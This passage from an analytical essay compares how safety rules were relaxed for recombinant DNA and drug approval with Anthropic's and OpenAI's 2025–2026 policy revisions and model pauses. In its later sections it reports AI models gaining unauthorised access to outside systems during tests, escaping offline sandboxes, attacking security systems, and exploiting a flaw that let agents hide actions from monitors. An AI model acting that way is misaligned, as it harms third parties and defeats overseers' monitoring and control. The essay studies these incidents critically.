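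The strongest test involved polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. NIH scientists put its genes into K-12 bacteria inside a high-containment laboratory, then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Bacteria that carried a single copy of the viral genes did not infect the mice. The team published these results in 1979, and in January 1980 the NIH moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment.

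The 1974 letter was based on a plausible danger and almost no data. The 1978 revision was based mainly on what scientists had learned about the host bacterium, and the 1980 revision also drew on a direct attempt to cause the feared harm. Meanwhile, laboratories had used the technique for several years without a known case of illness from it.

Berg and Singer, who helped to organise Asilomar, wrote twenty years later that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. By then laboratories had carried out millions of experiments without incident, most of them no longer regulated, and good high schools taught the technique. By the rule of three, a million experiments without an accident put the upper limit on the accident rate at three per million. This is much better evidence than a few dozen model-years without an AI disaster, partly because most of the safeguards had gone. The discovery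 that species exchange DNA in nature also gave scientists reason to expect the record to continue.

In hindsight, the restrictions were unnecessary. Given what was known at the time, however, even a small chance of a new epidemic could justify the moratorium, which covered only some experiments and lasted seven months. The guidelines were more of a burden. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory to use a suitable facility, although the NIH was already preparing to relax the rules.

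The scientists themselves disagreed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and campaigned against the rules. In March 1977, after a public outcry and threats of legislation, a television interviewer asked Berg whether he was sorry he had spoken out. According to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, he said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

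In 1995 he and Singer were more positive, arguing that openness had helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws and had made officials willing to adopt rules that could change as knowledge grew. This claim is hard to test, because the scientists' own warning caused some of the alarm that led politicians to consider such laws. But the form of the rules clearly mattered. The NIH could rewrite its guidelines without a vote in Congress, whereas ending the saccharin label took an act of Congress.

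Some restrictions also remained. Berg and Singer complain that regulators still treated genetically modified plants more strictly than plants from traditional breeding, whose genetic changes are often unknown. Experiments on the K-12 strain of E. coli could not show what would happen in a field, and many people remained suspicious of modified food.

### Drug approval and the visibility of errors

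In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more safety data. Congress responded to the disaster in 1962 by amending the law to require companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. But the existing safety rule had been enough to keep thalidomide off the US market, so the disaster was weak evidence for the effectiveness requirement.

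In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the amendments had caused patients a net loss equivalent to a tax of at least 5 to 10 per cent on everything Americans spent on drugs. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and sales data to estimate how much patients would have valued the missing ones. He concluded that patients had lost far more by going without good drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

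One reply was that the number of new drugs would have fallen anyway. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness for most of the 1960s. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests the amendments did reduce innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought.

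Peltzman also had to estimate how many useless drugs the amendments kept off the market. He inferred from sales that there had been few before 1962, assuming that doctors would stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. This is doubtful, because many patients recover without treatment and their doctors may credit the drug. The amendments also made the FDA review the drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged about three in ten of them ineffective. Preventing this waste was a larger benefit than Peltzman estimated, but the review didn't measure how many people died because of the delays.

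The FDA has a strong incentive to be cautious, whether or not caution is the right choice. Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified and often have lawyers, whereas the death of a patient waiting for a drug to be approved is usually recorded as a death from the disease. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

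The European Environment Agency describes the opposite bias in environmental policy, where the costs of acting are usually tangible, immediate and clearly allocated, while the harms of failing to act are vaguer and arrive later. A factory owner knows what a new chimney filter costs, but someone who develops lung disease thirty years later usually can't prove which factory was responsible. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, has published the opposing argument that precaution causes deaths by forgoing benefits, and the people who die are just as hard to identify.

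An error is more visible when its victims know they were harmed and can say what caused it. Which errors are visible differs between AI constraints. A biologist notices when a filter blocks a question, and a company knows what a postponed training run costs it. But a patient who would have benefited from a discovery made with the postponed model will never know. A hospital notices a cyberattack that shuts it down, while a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud may look like ordinary crime. Regulators who respond mainly to complaints could therefore be too strict about one danger and too lax about another.

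### How far the lessons apply to AI

The recombinant DNA rules were easy to revise partly because the evidence stayed relevant. Most laboratories used the K-12 strain of E. coli throughout, so a test from 1977 still applied in 1980. Saccharin is also still the same compound that earlier studies tested. AI developers replace their models within months, so a regulator who wanted to copy the NIH would have to tie each exemption to a measured level of ability.

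Contained experiments will also work better for some AI dangers than for others. The polyoma team could try to cause the harm itself, using mice in place of people. Researchers who study hacking can do something similar by building a practice network from the same software as a real one and letting a model attack it. Researchers who study biological weapons have only substitutes for the real task, and they disagree about how good those substitutes are. We should therefore expect evidence to correct an over-conservative constraint on hacking sooner than one on biology.

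Biologists could weaken their bacteria so that any that escaped would probably do no harm. There is no equally reliable way to stop people from retraining an open-weight model, but a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, much as a drug maker can withdraw a drug.

These cases differ most in who holds the evidence. Many universities worked with recombinant DNA and published their results, so critics of the rules could produce their own data. Drug companies run the trials but must give the results to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug. AI developers hold much of the best evidence about their models and make most release decisions themselves.

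The drug system also gives companies a reason to pay for trials, because they can't sell a drug until they have done so. An AI developer that can release a model behind a filter has much less reason to pay for a large human trial, even if the filter blocks thousands of harmless questions. Requiring trials before every release would repeat the delays that Peltzman objected to. A narrower rule would let the developer release the model at once but require it to keep the filter until it had published a trial that met an agreed standard. The developer would then have to decide whether removing the filter was worth the cost of the trial.

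## Developers' revisions of their own safety rules

The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments showed that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. An AI developer can relax its own rules for other reasons and without a regulator's permission. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough. Anthropic had concluded that part of the policy was badly designed, not that its models were less dangerous than it had thought.

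### What the older policy implied

Version 2.2 of the RSP, in force from May 2025, had two thresholds that called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. A model would cross the first if it could substantially help a state of moderate means develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's example was a team with the skills of new PhD biologists coming close to a world-class state programme. AI would cross the second if it sped up AI research so much that two years of progress at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 took one. Anthropic put that pace at about 35-fold a year, counting both extra computation and better methods, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold (35²) in a year.

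Anthropic expected both thresholds to require a further set of safeguards, ASL-4, which it never defined in detail. The AI research threshold required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's parameters. The policy's rules for failing to meet ASL-3 suggest that if Anthropic had fallen short of ASL-4, it would first have tried stopgap measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would have withdrawn the model or deleted its parameters, and it would have paused training any model at least as capable.

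Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to keep out state hackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of other work that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic illustrates the difficulty by citing the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". This comparison makes the old policy look slightly more demanding than it was. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund match the ASL-4 security standard to SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic had warned that it might need more than ASL-4, but it had not promised SL5.

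The company had also sounded more confident in 2025, when it said in version 2.2 that it believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite three months before that version took effect. He had long doubted that a company could protect its parameters against states if powerful AI arrived soon. The published policy gave no indication that one of its main advisers held this view.

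### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do:

| What AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
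| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Sabotage the work of people who rely on it | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Argue convincingly that the models won't make a later global catastrophe more likely |
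| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work and get outside review | Make the case for attackers backed by top states, for malicious insiders and for the models themselves |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. In the last row, it says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI unilaterally. The company's promises therefore fall further short of what it thinks is necessary as the danger grows.

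Anthropic still makes a narrow promise to pause. If it is about to develop a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, adds that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

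The company also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, and judged this system at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The goal wasn't trivial, since in February Anthropic had been only moderately confident of achieving it, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result.

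Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover some models that only its staff can use. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic had removed so much text that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. In April it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, to request a review and approve the reviewers. thezvi noted in October that METR had questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

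### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky starts from the premise that the staff who carry out a safety policy also have other work to do. An engineer who spends a month meeting one requirement can't spend that month on another, so a company should look for the largest reduction in risk for a given burden on its business. This reasoning applies the break-even rule inside a company, and it's hard to object to.

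His next premise is that when a rule takes great effort and brings little safety, staff try to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. He worries that this happened with ASL-3 security, where Anthropic concentrated on protecting model parameters and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but suspects that the company neglected many small improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. The only evidence for this is his own impression as an insider, and he isn't certain of it.

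He also expects unreasonable rules to provoke a backlash against safety policies in general. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The most important premise is that the old policy could discourage honest assessments of models. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have hurt the company badly. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

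A simple calculation shows how this pressure works. Let q be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, D what it costs the company to declare this, and L what the company loses if it stays silent and turns out to be wrong. A company that considers only its own interests will make the declaration when

q > D / L

Suppose L is $10 billion. Under a strict rule, where the declaration forces a pause that costs $5 billion, the company will make it only if it thinks the probability is above 50 per cent. Under a mild rule, where the declaration leads only to extra monitoring and reports that cost $100 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. If the company puts the probability at 20 per cent, only the mild rule adds any protection. At 90 per cent, the company would make the declaration under either rule, and the strict one would protect people better. Karnofsky's argument is therefore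 strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, and he expects Anthropic to remain in that position for a long time.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold in its old policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Crossing it would not have required a pause, so the removal is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic already had the necessary security, and it voluntarily published a report on the model's potential for sabotage that covered much of what the old policy would have required.

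A better test came in November, when Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. Version 2.2 would then have required security against states, so Karnofsky's argument would lead us to expect such a declaration under a milder rule. But companies can expect lawsuits if they hide risks from investors, and that may have mattered more than the new policy. The declaration also drew criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, notes that the Future of Life Institute faulted Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

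Even if strict consequences do distort a company's judgement, the company could keep the strict rule and let someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under both versions, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions about risk. An outside judge who lost nothing from a pause would feel much less pressure. Karnofsky sees practical obstacles to outside review. Few qualified organisations are free of ties to Anthropic's staff, and the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, because it couldn't rebut the reviewer in public without revealing secrets. These are reasons to introduce outside judgement gradually, and by October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices.

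Karnofsky's last premise is that a pause by one company would achieve little, because some rivals would see it as an opportunity and, without compelling evidence of danger, the company would look alarmist. He concludes that a company should set itself ambitious but achievable targets. His example is the ASL-3 filter. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. But he is unsure whether even this was worth the effort.

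### A broken promise?

Critics complain that Anthropic broke a promise. It had described the RSP as a "public commitment", and many people understood this to mean that it would pause alone if necessary. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy had an escape clause. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

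Anthropic says it never reached the point where the old policy required a pause, so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because people expect the company to keep it when pausing becomes difficult. The escape clause is only a partial defence, because it covered the case where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers move ahead.

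Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, but they came to prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. Karnofsky also considered drafting the new policy and keeping it in reserve. He admits this wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he rejected it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because loosening the rules at the last moment might have encouraged other companies to do the same.

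It is hard to see how a rule constrains a company that can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that the rewrite took a year of effort, and that the old policy worked mostly because missing a public goal would have been embarrassing. The history of ASL-3 partly supports him. Anthropic built the filters and the security, and kept them when they annoyed customers. But the cost was reasonable. Nobody has seen a developer keep a voluntary rule that would have stopped its main business for years, and Anthropic changed its rule before anyone could see whether it would. Outsiders should therefore expect such policies to produce moderately expensive safeguards, but should not count on them for a long pause.

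Critics also point out that the company profits from the change. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, and Amodei replied with his list of sacrifices the company had made. Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that it sometimes does so, but suspects that at other times circumstances left it no choice, in ways outsiders couldn't see.

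A financial motive doesn't make Karnofsky's reasons wrong, but it does mean his testimony about pressure and wasted effort needs support from people the company doesn't pay. Anthropic's actions after the change are better evidence than its statements about its motives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that delaying the training of its next model let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. No threshold in its policy required the delay, so Anthropic can hold back without having promised to. The fixes also suggest that a delay of weeks can improve security a good deal, even if stopping state hackers would take years.

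### Too strict for one company or for all?

Suppose it would take two years to secure a model against state hackers, and a careless rival will build an equally capable model in four months. If only one company pauses, thieves have to wait four months for a model to steal, compared with 24 months, six times as long, if every developer pauses. If the company's costs were the same in both cases, the danger would have to be about six times as likely to justify pausing alone as it would to justify a joint pause. In practice, pausing alone would cost the company more, because its customers could switch to the rival.

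Anthropic holds that its old standard was too strict only for a company acting alone. It kept much of that standard in its recommendations for the industry, and Karnofsky would want governments to enforce those recommendations if they had the political will. Anthropic's other choices follow the same pattern. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has committed to only 14 days.

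The weakness of this position is that someone has to bring about the collective rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic has promised less voluntary restraint, so it needs to work harder for rules that require it. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was lobbying for regulation less than its own argument implied it should.

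Some of the old policy would also have worked badly as a law. Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for future models, and that nobody could test with confidence whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy has not solved the testing problem. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its AI research threshold meant a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but slowing progress from other sources keeps the overall pace constant. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

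In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Under the July definition, that finding alone would not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The old policy's trigger was too vague, and its response was probably too strict for one company acting alone.

### The narrowing of ASL-3 security

Anthropic had made a smaller change to its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The old version required protection against all insiders except those who were highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new version did not require protection against any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's parameters.

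Anthropic argued that an amateur who wants a biological weapon is more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that only a few employees could steal one. It also argued that when AI can do a junior researcher's work, the main danger is that the AI will sabotage the company, a risk that has little to do with theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered. The standard still covered organised crime, but criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against them either. He also thought the timing suggested that Anthropic might have been breaking its own rule before changing it. He acknowledged that there were innocent explanations and that the immediate stakes were fairly low.

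The argument about biology is reasonable, since stealing a model is a poor option for an amateur. The argument about AI research is weaker, because a rival that stole a model capable of AI research could use it to speed up its own work. Neither argument depended on anything learned that month, so Anthropic could have published both much earlier and given outsiders time to respond.

The revisions may still have an innocent explanation, since people often notice that a requirement is unclear only when they have to meet it. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought ASL-3 had to protect against even sophisticated employees with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

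### Clauses about rivals

Some developers write the conditions for loosening a rule into the policy itself. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic already had a similar clause:

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
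|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
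| Anthropic, 2026 | It proceeds partly because rivals' models already make the overall risk high | Explain the comparison with rivals and its efforts to raise the alarm, and get approval from the board and the trust if the comparison plays a major role |

These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk. OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's 2024 trigger because a release is public, whereas judging that a rival is "about to" pass a threshold requires a forecast.

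OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer also prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies both make this promise, neither can use the other as an excuse to become the less careful of the two. But if a third developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, both companies can lower their safeguards to just above that level without breaking the promise.

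The condition about overall risk should limit this, but each company applies it separately. Suppose ten developers each decide that relaxing their safeguards would raise the total risk by 2 per cent. Each could call its increase negligible, but together they would raise the risk by about a fifth. The board approval that Anthropic introduced in 2026 makes such a decision harder to take quietly, although the board is part of the company that benefits from the decision.

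### How to recognise a sound revision

A company can give good reasons for almost any change it wants to make, so outsiders learn little from those reasons alone about whether evidence or convenience drove a revision. They need signs that are more common when evidence did.

The clearest sign is new data, especially data that could have supported the opposite decision. The subject of the data also matters. The NIH cited experiments on the danger itself. For version 3.0, Anthropic cited ambiguous test results, an inconclusive laboratory trial and nine months of running ASL-3. These support its claim that the thresholds were hard to apply, but they don't show that its models were less dangerous.

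The timing of a revision also helps show why it was made. Suppose 60 per cent of revisions made for convenience come just before a rule would bind, compared with 20 per cent of those driven by evidence. An outsider who initially thought both kinds equally likely should then put the probability that a last-minute revision was made for convenience at 75 per cent. There would still be a 25 per cent chance that the company was responding to new evidence. A public comment period before any loosening takes effect would make the two kinds easier to tell apart.

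It also helps to know whether the company tightened any rules. If its original policy was a poor guess, some of its rules were probably too lax, and a company correcting honest mistakes should find a few of those too. But a company can add a rule that is easy to follow to make up for dropping a burdensome one, so the size of each change matters more than the number of changes.

Four of Anthropic's revisions show very different combinations:

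| Revision | Evidence offered | Timing | Anything tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: longer interval between full tests, from three months to six | A year of experience with rushed tests | After the company finished its latest tests three days late | A new threshold for AI research |
| May 2025: narrower ASL-3 security | Arguments but no new data | Eight days before ASL-3 applied | Nothing |
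| February 2026: end of the broad promise to pause | Ambiguous tests, a laboratory trial and experience with ASL-3 | Before Anthropic judged that any model had crossed a higher threshold | Regular reports that cover some internal models |
| July 2026: narrower AI research threshold | Problems that came up in discussion | Four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met | A duty to disclose that it has removed text from a report |

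The May 2025 revision looks the most like a change made for convenience. The October 2024 revision is the easiest to defend, since better tests every six months may well reveal more than rushed ones every three. Version 3.0 falls between them because Anthropic made the change early, explained it at length and added real duties, but gave up far more than in any other revision. The July change would look worse if Anthropic had used the narrower threshold to avoid declaring that it had crossed it, but it still made the declaration.

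Of these signs, Anthropic does worst on who decides, because that hardly changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The trust gained power over outside reviews in April 2026, but it still can't veto a change to the policy. In July Anthropic also narrowed its promise to show staff fully unredacted Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Both are fair reasons, but fewer people inside the company can now check whether the published version leaves out something important.

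## The risks of relaxing too early, and how to relax in steps

If a filter is needless, biologists will complain about it and the developer can remove it at any time. But the developer may not learn for months that it has removed a filter it needed, and restoring the filter by then may not help.

### How early relaxation fails

Suppose a developer drops a safeguard and attackers then cause $10 million of harm a month with its model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can restore the safeguard once it notices the harm. If that takes three months, the mistake costs $30 million. If the developer instead published the model's weights, and attackers find them useful for three years, the mistake costs $360 million however soon anyone notices. If another company would have published a similar model within a year anyway, this developer's mistake accounts for only $120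 million of that. But attackers can also do more harm per month with open weights than with a hosted model because, as Anterola and colleagues note, people can copy open weights, retrain them, remove their safety training and build them into autonomous tools.

Competitors may copy the looser rule. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker conditions for acting, or conditions that outsiders can't easily check, the others come under pressure to match it. If four developers of equal size all adopt the looser rule, the harm is four times what the first one expected, and that company can undo only a quarter of it by reversing its decision. This argument rests on incentives, and companies don't always follow them. Anthropic dropped hacking from its safety policy in February 2026, but OpenAI was still applying its own hacking thresholds in September.

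Evidence that justifies relaxing a rule for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking ability in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had a model, Astra, that met the next threshold, Critical. With suitable tools, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing each step. If OpenAI had relaxed its hacking filters in February based on good evidence about that month's model, the evidence would have been out of date within seven months.

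Harm can also take a long time to discover. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

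One incident can't establish an average delay, but suppose harms take seven months on average to come to light, and that the chance of discovery stays the same from month to month. The share of first-day harms that people have discovered after t months is then

1 − e^(−t/7)

Three months after a relaxation, 35 per cent of the resulting harms would have been discovered, so a quiet first quarter would be weak evidence that the relaxation was safe. Discovering 95 per cent would take 21 months.

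### Two categories that companies dropped

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The original framework had rated how well each model could change people's minds, alongside abilities such as hacking. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

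Fourteen months later, the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results are evidence about models' ability to persuade. They don't show that OpenAI's change harmed anyone, or that the old framework would have stopped a release. But OpenAI's replacement measures don't set a level of persuasiveness at which it must add protection. If the company had kept the category, it would have had to decide whether results like these meant a model had reached that level.

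Anthropic's policy never had a working threshold for hacking. Version 2.2 said that AI able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but called the threshold and the safeguards "not clear at present". Version 3.0, a rewrite released in February 2026, dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic had tested its models' hacking abilities since February 2025 and continued to do so, but its policy did not commit it to act on the results.

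Anthropic's general reasons for rewriting the policy were that thresholds were hard to test and lists of safeguards were rigid. These reasons plausibly apply to hacking, for which the company hadn't managed to define a threshold at all. They support trying a different kind of rule, but they don't explain why the policy should have no rule for hacking.

The evidence suggests that this change did not cause the July incidents. The earliest one happened in January, a month before Anthropic dropped the category. The tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models ran without their usual hacking safeguards so that testers could measure the models' abilities. The old category had not required any safeguards, so dropping it removed none. OpenAI had hacking thresholds, and its agents still broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July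 2026. Neither these incidents nor the persuasion study shows that dropping a category caused harm.

A threshold may still have been useful. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools, even inside the company. Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold that could have prompted a similar step. A company that finds a category hard to define could, with little effort, keep a minimal version of it by continuing to test, publishing the results and stating which result would bring back a full rule.

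### When to resume: five cases from 2026

Developers and the US government stopped or delayed work on several advanced models in 2026, and then had to decide when it could continue.

| Constraint | Imposed by | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | US government | 12 June | 30 June |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest training run | OpenAI | After the Hugging Face incident in July | 28 August |
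| Halt to tests of Claude's hacking ability | Anthropic | After it found the incidents | By 31 August |
| Second halt to OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | 20 September | 1 October |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Late September | Still in force on 18 November |

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

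Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. The reported method therefore added little risk. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time. By Anthropic's account, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government first let some American organisations return to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and then lifted the order after 18 days.

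Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence for lifting a constraint, because the evidence concerns the danger itself. However, most of it comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. The evidence also suggests that the suspension was too strict a response to a narrow weakness. Afterwards, the new filter flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes relations between the company and the government as a fragile truce.

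In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks for the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI separately slowed its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the government about the delay.

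OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its own new safety and security requirements in place. It mentioned no outside approval. Twenty-three days later, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because the model may have been unrelated to the large run. But keeping models off the internet had been a central aim of the summer's work. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left a few services connected for purposes such as logging. When the company later used AI agents to attack its defences, they found weaknesses in almost all of those services. OpenAI had also tested its defences before the August restart, but evidently not thoroughly enough.

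**The September pause.** OpenAI relied mainly on the results of this larger attack when it ended its second pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a low standard, because a capable model may be able to exploit a harder route. OpenAI partly made up for this by blocking all internet access when training resumed on 1 October, so it lifted only part of the constraint.

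Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

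In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the previous version of Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56 per cent of the time. The good behaviour of one version apparently didn't carry over to the next. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was still holding the new model back on 18 November and required a safety review before each further stage.

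Anthropic stopped outside partners from testing the hacking ability of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it resumed its own tests with stronger isolation for the riskiest ones and a filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Its partners had to accept new rules, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, then reopened most of them but kept some closed until staff could review them by hand.

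Anthropic resumed this work before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. In July it had said the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later concluded that they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In a simulated version of the worst incident, newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

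Sealed tests can be safe even if nobody understands the model's behaviour, so I would not call the restart reckless. But Anthropic has little basis for loosening the seal until it understands that behaviour better.

### Loosening in steps

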